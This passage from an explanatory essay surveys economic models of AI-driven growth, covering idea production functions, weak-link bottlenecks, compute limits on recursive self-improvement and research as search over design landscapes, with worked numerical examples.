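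For the American economy as a whole, they used TFP growth as the measure of progress. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired. Effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and the slowdown in growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

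A national average could hide a steadier process in which research gets harder in old fields while new fields keep opening, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at particular technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop seeds, and declined similarly for cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies they studied.

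An OECD discussion of the findings describes a dispute about the measure. If researchers raise a crop yield from 100 to 110 in one decade and from 110 to 120 in the next, they add the same amount each time. But growth slips from 10 to 9 per cent, so research productivity falls by this measure. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the relevant question for a forecast of economic growth, which economists state in percentages.

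A more general idea production function allows for the decline:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with more researchers. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 1.68 times the progress, perhaps because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 2.4, the same number of researchers produces less than a fifth as much growth after technology has doubled. In the simple function, λ is 1 and β is 0.

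These values of λ and β are only illustrations, but their ratio is realistic. Technology can grow steadily only if the rise in S^λ keeps up with the rise in A^β. In the long run, therefore,

growth of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth of researchers.

Here λ ÷ β is about 0.31. Korinek and colleagues use 0.35, based on a later version of Bloom and colleagues' work.

If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 0.31 × 4, or about 1.25 per cent. This is roughly the rate rich countries have had, with a growing research workforce making up for research getting harder.

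Suppose the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold and then goes back to growing by 4 per cent a year. Technology at first grows by 7 per cent a year, but growth slows as research gets harder. After ten years, technology is 39 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Eventually it is higher by a factor of 10^0.31, or about 2, and its growth rate is back to 1.25 per cent. The workforce would have taken 58 years to grow tenfold at 4 per cent a year, so technology eventually reaches each level 58 years earlier than it would have without the jump.

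If the number of researchers doubles every year, technology eventually grows by a factor of 2^0.31, or about 24 per cent, each year. Growth reaches about 10 per cent after five years and a little over 20 per cent after ten. The first decade brings as much technological progress as about 81 years at the old rate. Ideas keep getting harder to find, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to more than offset this.

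The 81 years depend on λ as well as on the ratio of λ to β. With a λ of 0.25 and a β of 0.8, the ratio and the long-run growth rate are the same, but extra researchers add much less at first, so a yearly doubling brings only about 24 years' worth of progress in the first decade. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3.2, it brings 102. Economists can estimate the ratio from a long period of steady growth, but they can learn much less about λ alone from it. This is a serious gap for a ten-year forecast, which depends heavily on how much thousands of new AI researchers would duplicate each other's work.

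Korinek and colleagues use the same kind of equation and find that the extra research from AI has almost no effect on technology by 2030. They assume that AI does not change the share of GDP that goes to research, so AI adds to research only as much as it adds to GDP. Even in their extreme scenario, research input is only about 32 per cent higher in 2030. This would eventually put technology 10 per cent ahead, but the gain takes decades to build up and reaches only 0.6 per cent by 2030. They also leave out feedback from new ideas to AI, and they describe their estimate as probably a lower bound. Most of the difference in results comes from research input rising by 32 per cent instead of doubling every year.

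### When AI can do every job

Economists often describe a whole economy with a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which

output = A × capital^⅓ × labour^⅔.

The exponents match the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Treating AI as a perfect substitute for labour means adding the number of AI workers to the number of people. Tom Cunningham does this in a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, where he imagines AI that can do every task any human can, including physical work through robots. In his scenario, the United States starts with 100 million such workers, about the number of top-end AI chips he expects in the world by 2030, and the number of workers doubles every year.

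The country has roughly 170 million human workers, so in the first year total labour rises from 270 million to 370 million. That raises output by 23 per cent. People soon become a small part of the total, and in the fifth year labour grows by 90 per cent. Once labour is doubling every year, output rises each year by a factor of

2^⅔ = 1.59,

which is 59 per cent growth, with no new technology and no extra capital.

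But an economy with rising output can also invest more. Suppose it starts with capital worth three years' output, invests a fifth of its output each year, and loses a twentieth of its capital to wear. If labour doubles every year, annual output growth reaches about 78 per cent after five years and 97 per cent after ten. In the long run, output doubles every year along with labour. If AI also doubles the number of researchers every year, technology eventually grows by 24 per cent a year and output nearly triples each year.

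These figures come from standard equations with AI entered as ordinary labour, though they are not believable as a forecast. None of the AI workers is cleverer than a person or has an idea that a person could not have had. Such a model can therefore produce explosive growth just from a very rapid increase in the number of workers.

In an ordinary economy, saving alone cannot sustain growth, because each new machine has fewer people to run it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) explains how this changes once machines can do people's jobs. Firms can then build both the equipment and the robots to operate it, so building more machines can keep output growing even without better technology. If technology also improves, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

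Natural resources would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other resources in fixed supply account for 5 per cent of output. Growth no longer speeds up for ever, but it remains very fast. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, an economy where capital's share of output is a third grows by about 1.5 per cent. When machines can also replace labour, capital's share rises to 95 per cent and the growth rate to 20 per cent. An indispensable resource could eventually stop growth, though Trammell and Korinek doubt this will happen soon. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

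Slow adoption would delay the effect more than prevent it. Cunningham considers an economy that closes about 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, and so would take 20 years to close half of it. With labour doubling and capital fixed, actual output would rise by only 1 per cent in the first year, but the gap would widen so fast that by the sixth year actual output would rise by 26 per cent.

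He also answers economists who expect growth to be held back by a few tasks that only humans can do. He assumes that AI can do everything, so his argument does not apply while any task still needs a person. This reply is logically correct, but it leaves open when, if ever, AI will meet such a demanding definition.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook model can produce an explosion, and they are "extremely bullish" about what AI will be able to do. But they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. For an explosion to happen, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending their money on what machines make, there would have to be buyers for all the extra output, and automated research would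 have to produce very fast progress. Moll and Imas doubt that all of this will happen together, and they have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

If income grows by 4.7 per cent a year, it doubles in 15 years, which would already be extraordinary for a rich country. At 16.6 per cent a year, it grows tenfold in the same period.

### AI researchers count workers too

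People who work on AI often forecast far more growth than economists do, but many of them also treat AI as extra workers. Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" is a population of very able, fast workers. According to Moll and Imas, he thinks AI could push economic growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has suggested that by 2035 anyone should be able to draw on as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 had combined.

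The idea production function gives a rough check on Amodei's prediction that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, a sudden tenfold rise in researchers produces roughly 36 years' worth of progress in the first ten years, and a hundredfold rise produces roughly 83. These exponents describe whole economies, and biology may differ because its experiments and trials are slow. But the calculation suggests that progress on the scale Amodei predicts depends more on an enormous research workforce than on a new kind of discovery.

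MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power for their largest training runs, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, add roughly another factor of three.

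At first, growth in AI's contribution hardly affects total research. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year and AI does one, and AI's contribution rises tenfold every year. Total research goes from 101 units to 110, then to 200, then to 1,100. Its annual growth rate rises from 9 per cent to 82 and then to 450, though AI's contribution has grown at the same rate throughout. A forecaster who looked only at total research would see something like a discontinuity in the second or third year.

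MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. People in this story make the same discoveries, but sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development.

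*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Thore Graepel, who also worked on AlphaZero, starts from similar trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on AI hardware rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms let the same hardware do three times as much. Multiplied together, these come to about 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. After ten years the increase would be ten-billion-fold, so for every AI system that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

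Genewein and colleagues warn that better models may each need far more computing power, and that companies may use much of the supply for other things, such as training and simulations. Either would mean fewer AI workers. Their definition of superintelligence also compares AI with a workforce: a system must be more capable than a large organisation of people. They describe four routes to it: continuing to scale up existing systems, having large groups of AI agents work together, using AI to speed up AI research, and finding a new kind of AI altogether. The last is the hardest to treat as an increase in the number of workers.

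If the number of effective researchers rose tenfold every year, the idea production function implies that technology would double every year. But Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy cover only a 23-fold rise in research effort, over about seven decades. AI would exceed that rise in less than 18 months at this pace.

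## When do bottlenecks win, and when does growth run away?

Explosive growth in these models depends on AI workers that can do every task. If people still have to do even a few tasks, and improve at them slowly, those weak links, as economists call them, can hold back everything else.

### The weak-link argument

Farming once made up 90 per cent of American GDP and now makes up 0.8 per cent, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Machines made food so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things, such as health care and housing, where productivity has risen less. An economy that keeps automating therefore comes to consist mostly of whatever is hard to automate.

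Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) explains that in their model AI could in principle replace people in research and make growth infinite, but sectors that are hard to improve keep it finite. In 2025, Benjamin Jones made the same point about the steps of a research project. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Charles Jones argues that growth will speed up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

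Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 90 spent on reading, design and analysis and 10 on lab tests. If AI cuts the 90 hours to zero and changes nothing else, a project takes 10 hours and the same researchers finish ten times as many. They can't exceed that, however good the AI gets, unless the lab tests also take less time. If AI makes the 90 hours of work only ten times faster, a project takes 19 hours and research runs 5.3 times faster. If it makes that work a hundred times faster, research runs 9.2 times faster. Speeding it up further would add little, while halving the lab time would nearly double output.

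The general formula for combining tasks is

output = (a₁ × Y₁^r + a₂ × Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Each Y is the amount of one task done, each a is that task's weight, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. With a σ of 0.3, r is about −2.3. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so an abundant task adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarce tasks determine total output. If two tasks have equal weight and one becomes unlimited, output rises by only 35 per cent. With a σ of 0.5, output doubles, and with a σ of 1 or more, it has no limit.

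The tenfold ceiling in the research example rests on two assumptions. The first is that every project needs its 10 hours of testing, whatever happens to the other steps. But researchers with free design software might screen a thousand compounds on a computer and test only the best few. With a σ of 0.3, this substitution would raise the gain from 10 times to about 27. The second assumption is that the people who did the design work can move to testing. If they can't, perhaps because the equipment is already in use all day, the gain at the same σ is only 2.7 times.

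### Jones and Tonetti's numbers

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a March 2026 draft by Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, fits a model of this type to American history. As in Acemoglu's model, a firm automates a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The firm gains nothing at first, because the two cost the same at the moment of the switch, but it gains later because machines improve much faster than people do. In the model, if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their TFP growth up to 2023.

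The historical part of Jones and Tonetti's argument depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. They asked it to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one over the years, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". The answers imply that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, and that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

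Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP, and with this σ, machines that did all software tasks with unlimited productivity would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. This second result assumes nothing else changes. If the displaced workers did the remaining human jobs as well as the people already in them, the formula would give a gain of about 48 per cent. The result is also sensitive to σ, and at 0.75 GDP would more than triple even if the displaced workers did nothing.

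In the model's projections, machines take over tasks in research as well as in ordinary production. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. One projection uses the record of American business as a whole, and the other treats every industry as if it were like the computer industry.

| | Like American business so far | Like the computer industry |
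|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Extra income from each 1% rise in output, through new ideas | 0.95% | 2.06% |

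In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person.

The last row shows why the long-run results differ so much. In the first case, if output rises by 1 per cent, the extra research it pays for eventually adds another 0.95 per cent, which in turn adds 0.90 per cent, and so on, for a total of 20 per cent. In the second case, each round is bigger than the one before, so the total grows without limit. With population growing by 1 per cent a year, feedback of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19 per cent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get there. Feedback of 0.90 would imply 9 per cent. Nobody can measure the feedback precisely enough to choose between those values, so the near-term results are more reliable than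 the long-run ones.

Even the near-term results have changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier version in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) discusses a version in which growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then, thinking that automation will come sooner than it does in the model.

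### What separates Davidson and colleagues

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) make a very different forecast in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. Suppose that doubling the quality of software makes software research 1.5 times as fast in absolute terms. Because that is less than double, software's percentage growth slows down. But if better software also helps to design better chips, and doubling the quality of chips makes software research another 1.4 times as fast, doubling both makes it 2.1 times as fast. If chip research benefits in the same way, percentage growth speeds up in both fields, although it would not have sped up in either field alone.

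In a second loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. They run a simple simulation, fitted to recent trends in AI, in which all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors are automated. Within six years, technology reaches a singularity, the date at which the equations give an infinite value.

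Jones and Tonetti differ from Davidson and colleagues in how fast the remaining human tasks disappear. Both models have a loop from ideas to automation and another from output to research, and growth in Jones and Tonetti's model also explodes once machines do everything. The elasticity of substitution alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti derive the speed of automation from the past. At the starting rates in their two cases, machines would need about 40 years or 17 years to halve the share of tasks that people do. Davidson and colleagues start their simulation with AI that does all software research and work out what would follow.

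Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how much this matters. When capital's share of income is steady, and leaving aside a small drag that fades with time,

growth of income per person = people's own improvement + x ÷ (1 − σ),

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If people improve by 0.5 per cent a year and σ is 0.3, an x of 1.7 gives growth of 2.9 per cent. An x of 20 gives 29 per cent, with exactly the same σ. A low elasticity therefore ties growth to the pace at which AI removes the weak links, and says nothing about what that pace will be. The record since 1950 is the best evidence available for machines of the kind people have built so far. It is much weaker evidence about AI that can do a software researcher's whole job, which the historical data do not contain.

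### Is computing power a bottleneck?

An intelligence explosion could begin inside AI companies long before AI does most jobs. AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, and compute to test them. Better software lets a company run more AI systems as researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't provide more chips for testing their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when AI systems doing AI research could keep speeding up their own progress with a fixed stock of chips, assuming they are already as good at this research as people. The answer depends on two parameters of the idea production function, λ (the gain from more researchers) and β (how fast ideas get harder to find).

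| How well more thinking can replace compute for experiments | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity above 1) | λ greater than β |
| Moderately (elasticity of exactly 1) | λ × the weight of thinking in research greater than β |
| Poorly (elasticity below 1) | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

With a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, doubling software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, which raises progress by a factor of 1.68. Ideas also become harder to find by a factor of 1.41, but the gain is larger, so growth still speeds up. If thinking and compute each have half the weight in research, the gain is only a factor of 1.30, and progress slows down. In the third row, more thinkers soon add nothing. An explosion would then require conditions in which human researchers alone could have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

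For the economy as a whole, λ is only about a third of β. AI researcher Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated in 2024 that λ might exceed β in software, though their evidence was mixed.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay and companies respond by using far more compute per researcher, the two must be good substitutes. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which puts AI research in the first row of the table. Then they counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the biggest current models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, effectively zero, which puts AI research in the last row.

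The same history can give both answers. Suppose that over some years the price of compute falls to a tenth while pay stays the same, and a company comes to use 100 times as much compute per researcher. Compute use has risen by much more than the price has fallen, so compute looks like a good substitute for people, with an elasticity of 2. But suppose the largest models have also become 100 times bigger. Each full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much as before, and the company still runs the same number per researcher. It has not replaced any experiments with thinking even though they became much more expensive, so the elasticity is 0.

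The right calculation depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If researchers can always learn from tests a thousandth of the size of the biggest model, they can run a thousand times as many tests, but that number still shrinks as models grow. If AI became steadily better than people at learning from small tests, the bottleneck would ease.

The data are too limited to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI put about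 90 per cent of its research and development compute into experiments in 2024 and only 10 per cent into final training runs. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

AI researchers also compete with experiments for chips. In early 2025, Inference Magazine quoted a DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times more compute would make work on the company's Gemini models about five times faster. The magazine concluded that a company short of compute should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people. That rule is too strict, because an average idea can be worth testing when there are few others, but the magazine is right to warn against counting the same chips as available for both AI researchers and experiments.

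Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. This approach doesn't require the elasticity. They roughly estimate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each point added at least 15 per cent to research productivity. Since coding agents arrived, each point has added about 9 per cent, and that figure seems to be rising.

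They also expect weak links within AI research. Suppose AI can improve only one part of training, which uses half the compute. Even unlimited improvement to that part would only halve the total compute needed. Progress would come in a spurt, then stall until AI learned to help with the other half.

### Limits on speed

A vast number of AI workers may also run out of separate research tasks to do. Standard growth models assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because research can be divided into only so many useful pieces at once. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion.

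Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how long each round of improvement takes. Equations like those of Davidson and colleagues can reach infinity by a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. At some point it will stop shrinking, because training and testing a new model takes time. Even without a singularity, AI could become about 1,000 times as capable in a year if each generation took three months and the first doubled AI's capabilities, the second multiplied them by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, so the practical question is how far AI gets before the equations stop applying.

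### Experiments, regulation and slow adoption

Outside AI companies, research often has to wait for physical processes. Inference Magazine looked at chips, robotics and biomedicine, and expected the main limit in all three to be how many experiments laboratories can run. One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose and design them more carefully. Another is that a richer economy can build more laboratories, which is the second loop in Davidson and colleagues' model. But neither careful design nor extra laboratories would make cells grow faster or shorten a five-year study of a drug's effects.

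The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research can go ahead without waiting for any of this. The field has measurable targets, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and improvements in one area tend to carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing images too. Patel therefore expects AI that is good mainly at AI research to lead quickly to AI that is good at nearly everything. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could instead get much better at improving algorithms but not become more useful elsewhere until it gets data that only the outside world can supply.

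Somebody has to be legally responsible for a diagnosis or a building, and Inference Magazine expects this to keep people in many jobs as managers of AI agents. An AI company needs far fewer permissions for its internal research, though governments could still restrict that research. Cunningham and colleagues say politics could slow the use of AI substantially even if the technical conditions for an acceleration are met.

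Earlier technologies were adopted slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920. Electric light and home computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households. Allowing for such delays, Inference Magazine estimated that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to yearly growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, slow adoption in most of the economy need not prevent an explosion, which requires only 5 per cent automation outside software. Trammell and Korinek conclude more cautiously that automating research without also automating ordinary production may not be enough to transform growth.

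### How far apart the forecasters are

In November 2026 Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on Patel's podcast. According to Patel's summary of the episode, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 per cent chance. During the debate, Erdil said 10 to 20 per cent over three years.

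They differ mainly over whether AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could speed up their own progress many times over before the speed-up fades. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that they could, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support his view. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025, Patel introduced him on the same podcast as someone who thought human-level AI was three decades away, so even the sceptic in this debate has moved his forecast much earlier.

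Other forecasts from 2026 are also high. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (reported in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent (quoted in Lermen, 2026). Clark's forecast is only about automation, which would not guarantee an explosion, because limited compute or harder problems could still hold progress back.

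Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge, and that either number is high enough to require a serious plan. Their expectations for 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

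## How could an AI researcher differ from many human ones?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much a growing workforce of AI researchers could speed up its own progress. To transform discovery as AlphaZero transformed games, AI would also have to be able to find things that a very large number of people would miss. The clearest theory of how that could happen comes from economists who treat research as a search. Each possible design, such as a drug molecule or a recipe for an alloy, has a value, and researchers try designs until they find a good one. The values of all the designs form a search landscape, and the shape of that landscape determines how much advantage a clever searcher has over many ordinary ones.

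### Random, rugged and regular landscapes

Tom Cunningham distinguishes three kinds of landscape. On a random landscape, knowing one design's value doesn't help predict another's. On a rugged landscape, similar designs have similar values, but with many unpredictable bumps. On a regular landscape, the values follow a rule, so a researcher who works out the rule from a few designs can predict the rest.

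The random landscape goes back to Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997). Kortum wanted to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of researchers rose sixfold. In his model, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and a breakthrough is a draw that beats the best technique so far. If the draws all come from the same distribution, the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best yet, and the thousandth 1 in 1,000. A thousand draws produce seven or eight breakthroughs on average, and a million only about 14.

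Technology can still grow steadily if the distribution has a long upper tail, so that each record beats the last by a similar percentage on average. In a Pareto distribution, the standard example, the best of n draws rises in proportion to n^(1/θ), where θ (theta) measures how thin the tail is. If θ is 3.2, ten times as many draws make the best technique about twice as good. This relationship is the idea production function from the growth models, with a λ of 1 and a β of 3.2. So a landscape with no structure produces the equation in which AI counts as extra workers. Other assumptions can produce the same equation, so its fit with history doesn't prove that research is random.

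Callander (2011), in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, replaces independent draws with a Brownian path, the jagged line traced by a random walk. People searching along this path learn from what others have tried. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, use the same kind of path to model how answers vary across scientific questions. A known answer helps researchers guess the answers to similar questions, but their guesses become less certain as the questions become less similar.

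Suppose researchers know the answers to two questions one unit apart, and the path has a variance of 1 per unit of distance. Their best guess for the midpoint is the average of the two answers, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they find three more answers, evenly spaced between the first two, the largest standard deviation falls to 0.25. Halving it again takes twelve more. Nobody can guess better than by drawing a straight line between the nearest known points, because the steps between them are random.

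Even a good reasoner can get better at choosing questions. Carnehl and Schneider find that an answer is most valuable at an intermediate distance from existing knowledge. Researchers can already guess the answer to a nearby question fairly well, and the answer to a distant one does little to improve their guesses about the questions in between. Funding a "moonshot", a question too distant to be worth pursuing for its own sake, is sometimes worthwhile in the long run because later researchers can use its answer to fill in the gap. But people can learn and share rules like these, so knowing them gives AI little advantage.

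### What hidden structure is worth

Better reasoning helps much more when old data can predict new points. Suppose a design is a single number x between 0 and 1, perhaps the share of an additive in an alloy, and a researcher wants the lowest cost. The costs follow an exact quadratic curve. The researcher knows this but doesn't know which quadratic it is. Three trials give a cost of 1.36 at x = 0, 1.16 at x = 0.5 and 2.96 at x = 1. Only one quadratic passes through all three points:

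cost = 4x² − 2.4x + 1.36.

Its minimum is at x = 2.4 ÷ 8 = 0.3, so the fourth trial hits it exactly.

A researcher who picks values at random has a 0.2 per cent chance on each trial of landing within 0.001 of the minimum, so needs about 500 trials on average. Getting within a millionth takes about 500,000 trials, while the researcher who fits the curve needs only four in either case.

The gap between well-chosen trials and random search becomes enormous when a design has many variables. A quadratic in ten variables has 66 unknown coefficients, so 66 well-chosen trials are enough to determine it, and the next can be run at its minimum. Random search would need about 10^27 trials to get within 0.001 on all ten variables at once, which is more than any plausible workforce could run. This is the purest theoretical case for expecting AI to transform discovery as AlphaZero transformed games.

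On a random landscape, a clever researcher has no such advantage. Past results, however many, give no information about the next design, so a genius's next trial is worth as much as anyone else's.

But real researchers do not usually search at random. Somebody who knows only that the cost first falls and then rises can use each trial to narrow the range, and get within 0.001 of the minimum in about 15 trials. Needing four trials instead of 15 is a useful improvement but not a revolutionary one, so AI gains a lot only from structure that people are not already using.

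The example also depends on exact measurements. If the cost at x = 0.5 were measured 0.1 too high, the fitted curve would have its minimum near 0.278, which is off by 22 times the tolerance. The researcher would have to repeat the trials, and an AI would also have to wait for the new results.

Cunningham uses this idea to question the claim that AI research will always have to wait for experiments. A problem that depends on many separate unknowns requires new data, but if a few underlying factors explain most of it, thinking harder about old data can replace new experiments. Cunningham says many fields that seemed to depend on many separate unknowns have turned out to depend mostly on a few factors. Protein folding is one example, since DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from shapes that scientists had already measured.

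Go has plenty of structure too. AlphaZero's network could evaluate positions it had never seen, which would be impossible if the values of positions were random. But in Jones's toy model of Hex, each player draws random numbers and the highest wins, so the landscape of whole strategies is random. A game's positions can form a regular landscape while its strategies form one closer to random. The program would then learn to judge positions from relatively few examples, but each further improvement in its overall play would take more compute than the last.

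### AI as a guide to what to test

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing something specific and testing it. In their main example, a team wants a drug that binds to a malfunctioning protein. The team's idea gives it a set of candidate molecules, exactly one of which works.

Finding the right molecule among a million by testing them in random order takes about 500,000 tests on average. If an AI model has learned from earlier drugs which kinds of molecule tend to bind, and each molecule it suggests has a 1 per cent chance of being the right one, the team needs about 100 tests. The model doesn't have to explain why a molecule works, but binding must follow patterns that are regular enough for earlier drugs to help predict new ones.

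Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, says that a problem suited to AI must have too many combinations to try them all, a clear objective to train the AI on, and enough data or a simulator that can produce it. The "Hassabis hypothesis", as Agrawal and colleagues call it, is that many problems meet these requirements and cannot be solved in other ways.

The equation multiplies a team's productivity in each of the four stages to get its overall productivity, but making one stage ten times better doesn't always bring ten times as many discoveries. Suppose each design takes 100 tests and a scientist can do five tests a month, so a team needs 20 scientists to test a design within a month. Suppose also that the team has a 10 per cent chance each month of coming up with a question and an idea worth testing. It then makes a discovery about every ten months.

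AI then cuts the number of tests per design from 100 to ten. Two scientists can now do the testing, but they still have something worth testing only about once every ten months. The other 18 could form nine new teams of two. Discoveries would rise tenfold if each small team found good questions and ideas as often as the original team of 20 did. If good questions depend on a few exceptional people, discoveries would rise much less. Once the AI's first suggestion is always right, better design software can't help, because the remaining limit is how often scientists find good questions.

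Agrawal and colleagues also treat finding an idea as a search, through combinations of existing ideas. With A existing ideas there are 2^A − 1 combinations, which for 100 ideas is about 10^30. The number a team can actually examine is

((2^A)^φ − 1) ÷ φ,

where φ (phi) is roughly the percentage rise in combinations examined when the number of possible combinations rises by 1 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues let φ shrink to zero, and the formula becomes 0.69 × A. A team with 100 existing ideas can then examine 69 combinations, and a team with 200 can examine 139. This keeps their model in line with the simple idea production function. They make the choice deliberately, as a discipline, because models of combinatorial search produce explosive growth so easily.

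A small increase in φ greatly increases the number of combinations a team can examine. If φ is 0.1, the team with 100 ideas can examine about 10,000 combinations, and the team with 200 can examine about ten million. In this formula, AI that acts like extra workers adds more teams with φ at zero, while something like AlphaZero would raise φ. Agrawal and colleagues rule out the second possibility by assumption, partly because they expect human judgement to remain essential for picking out promising combinations.

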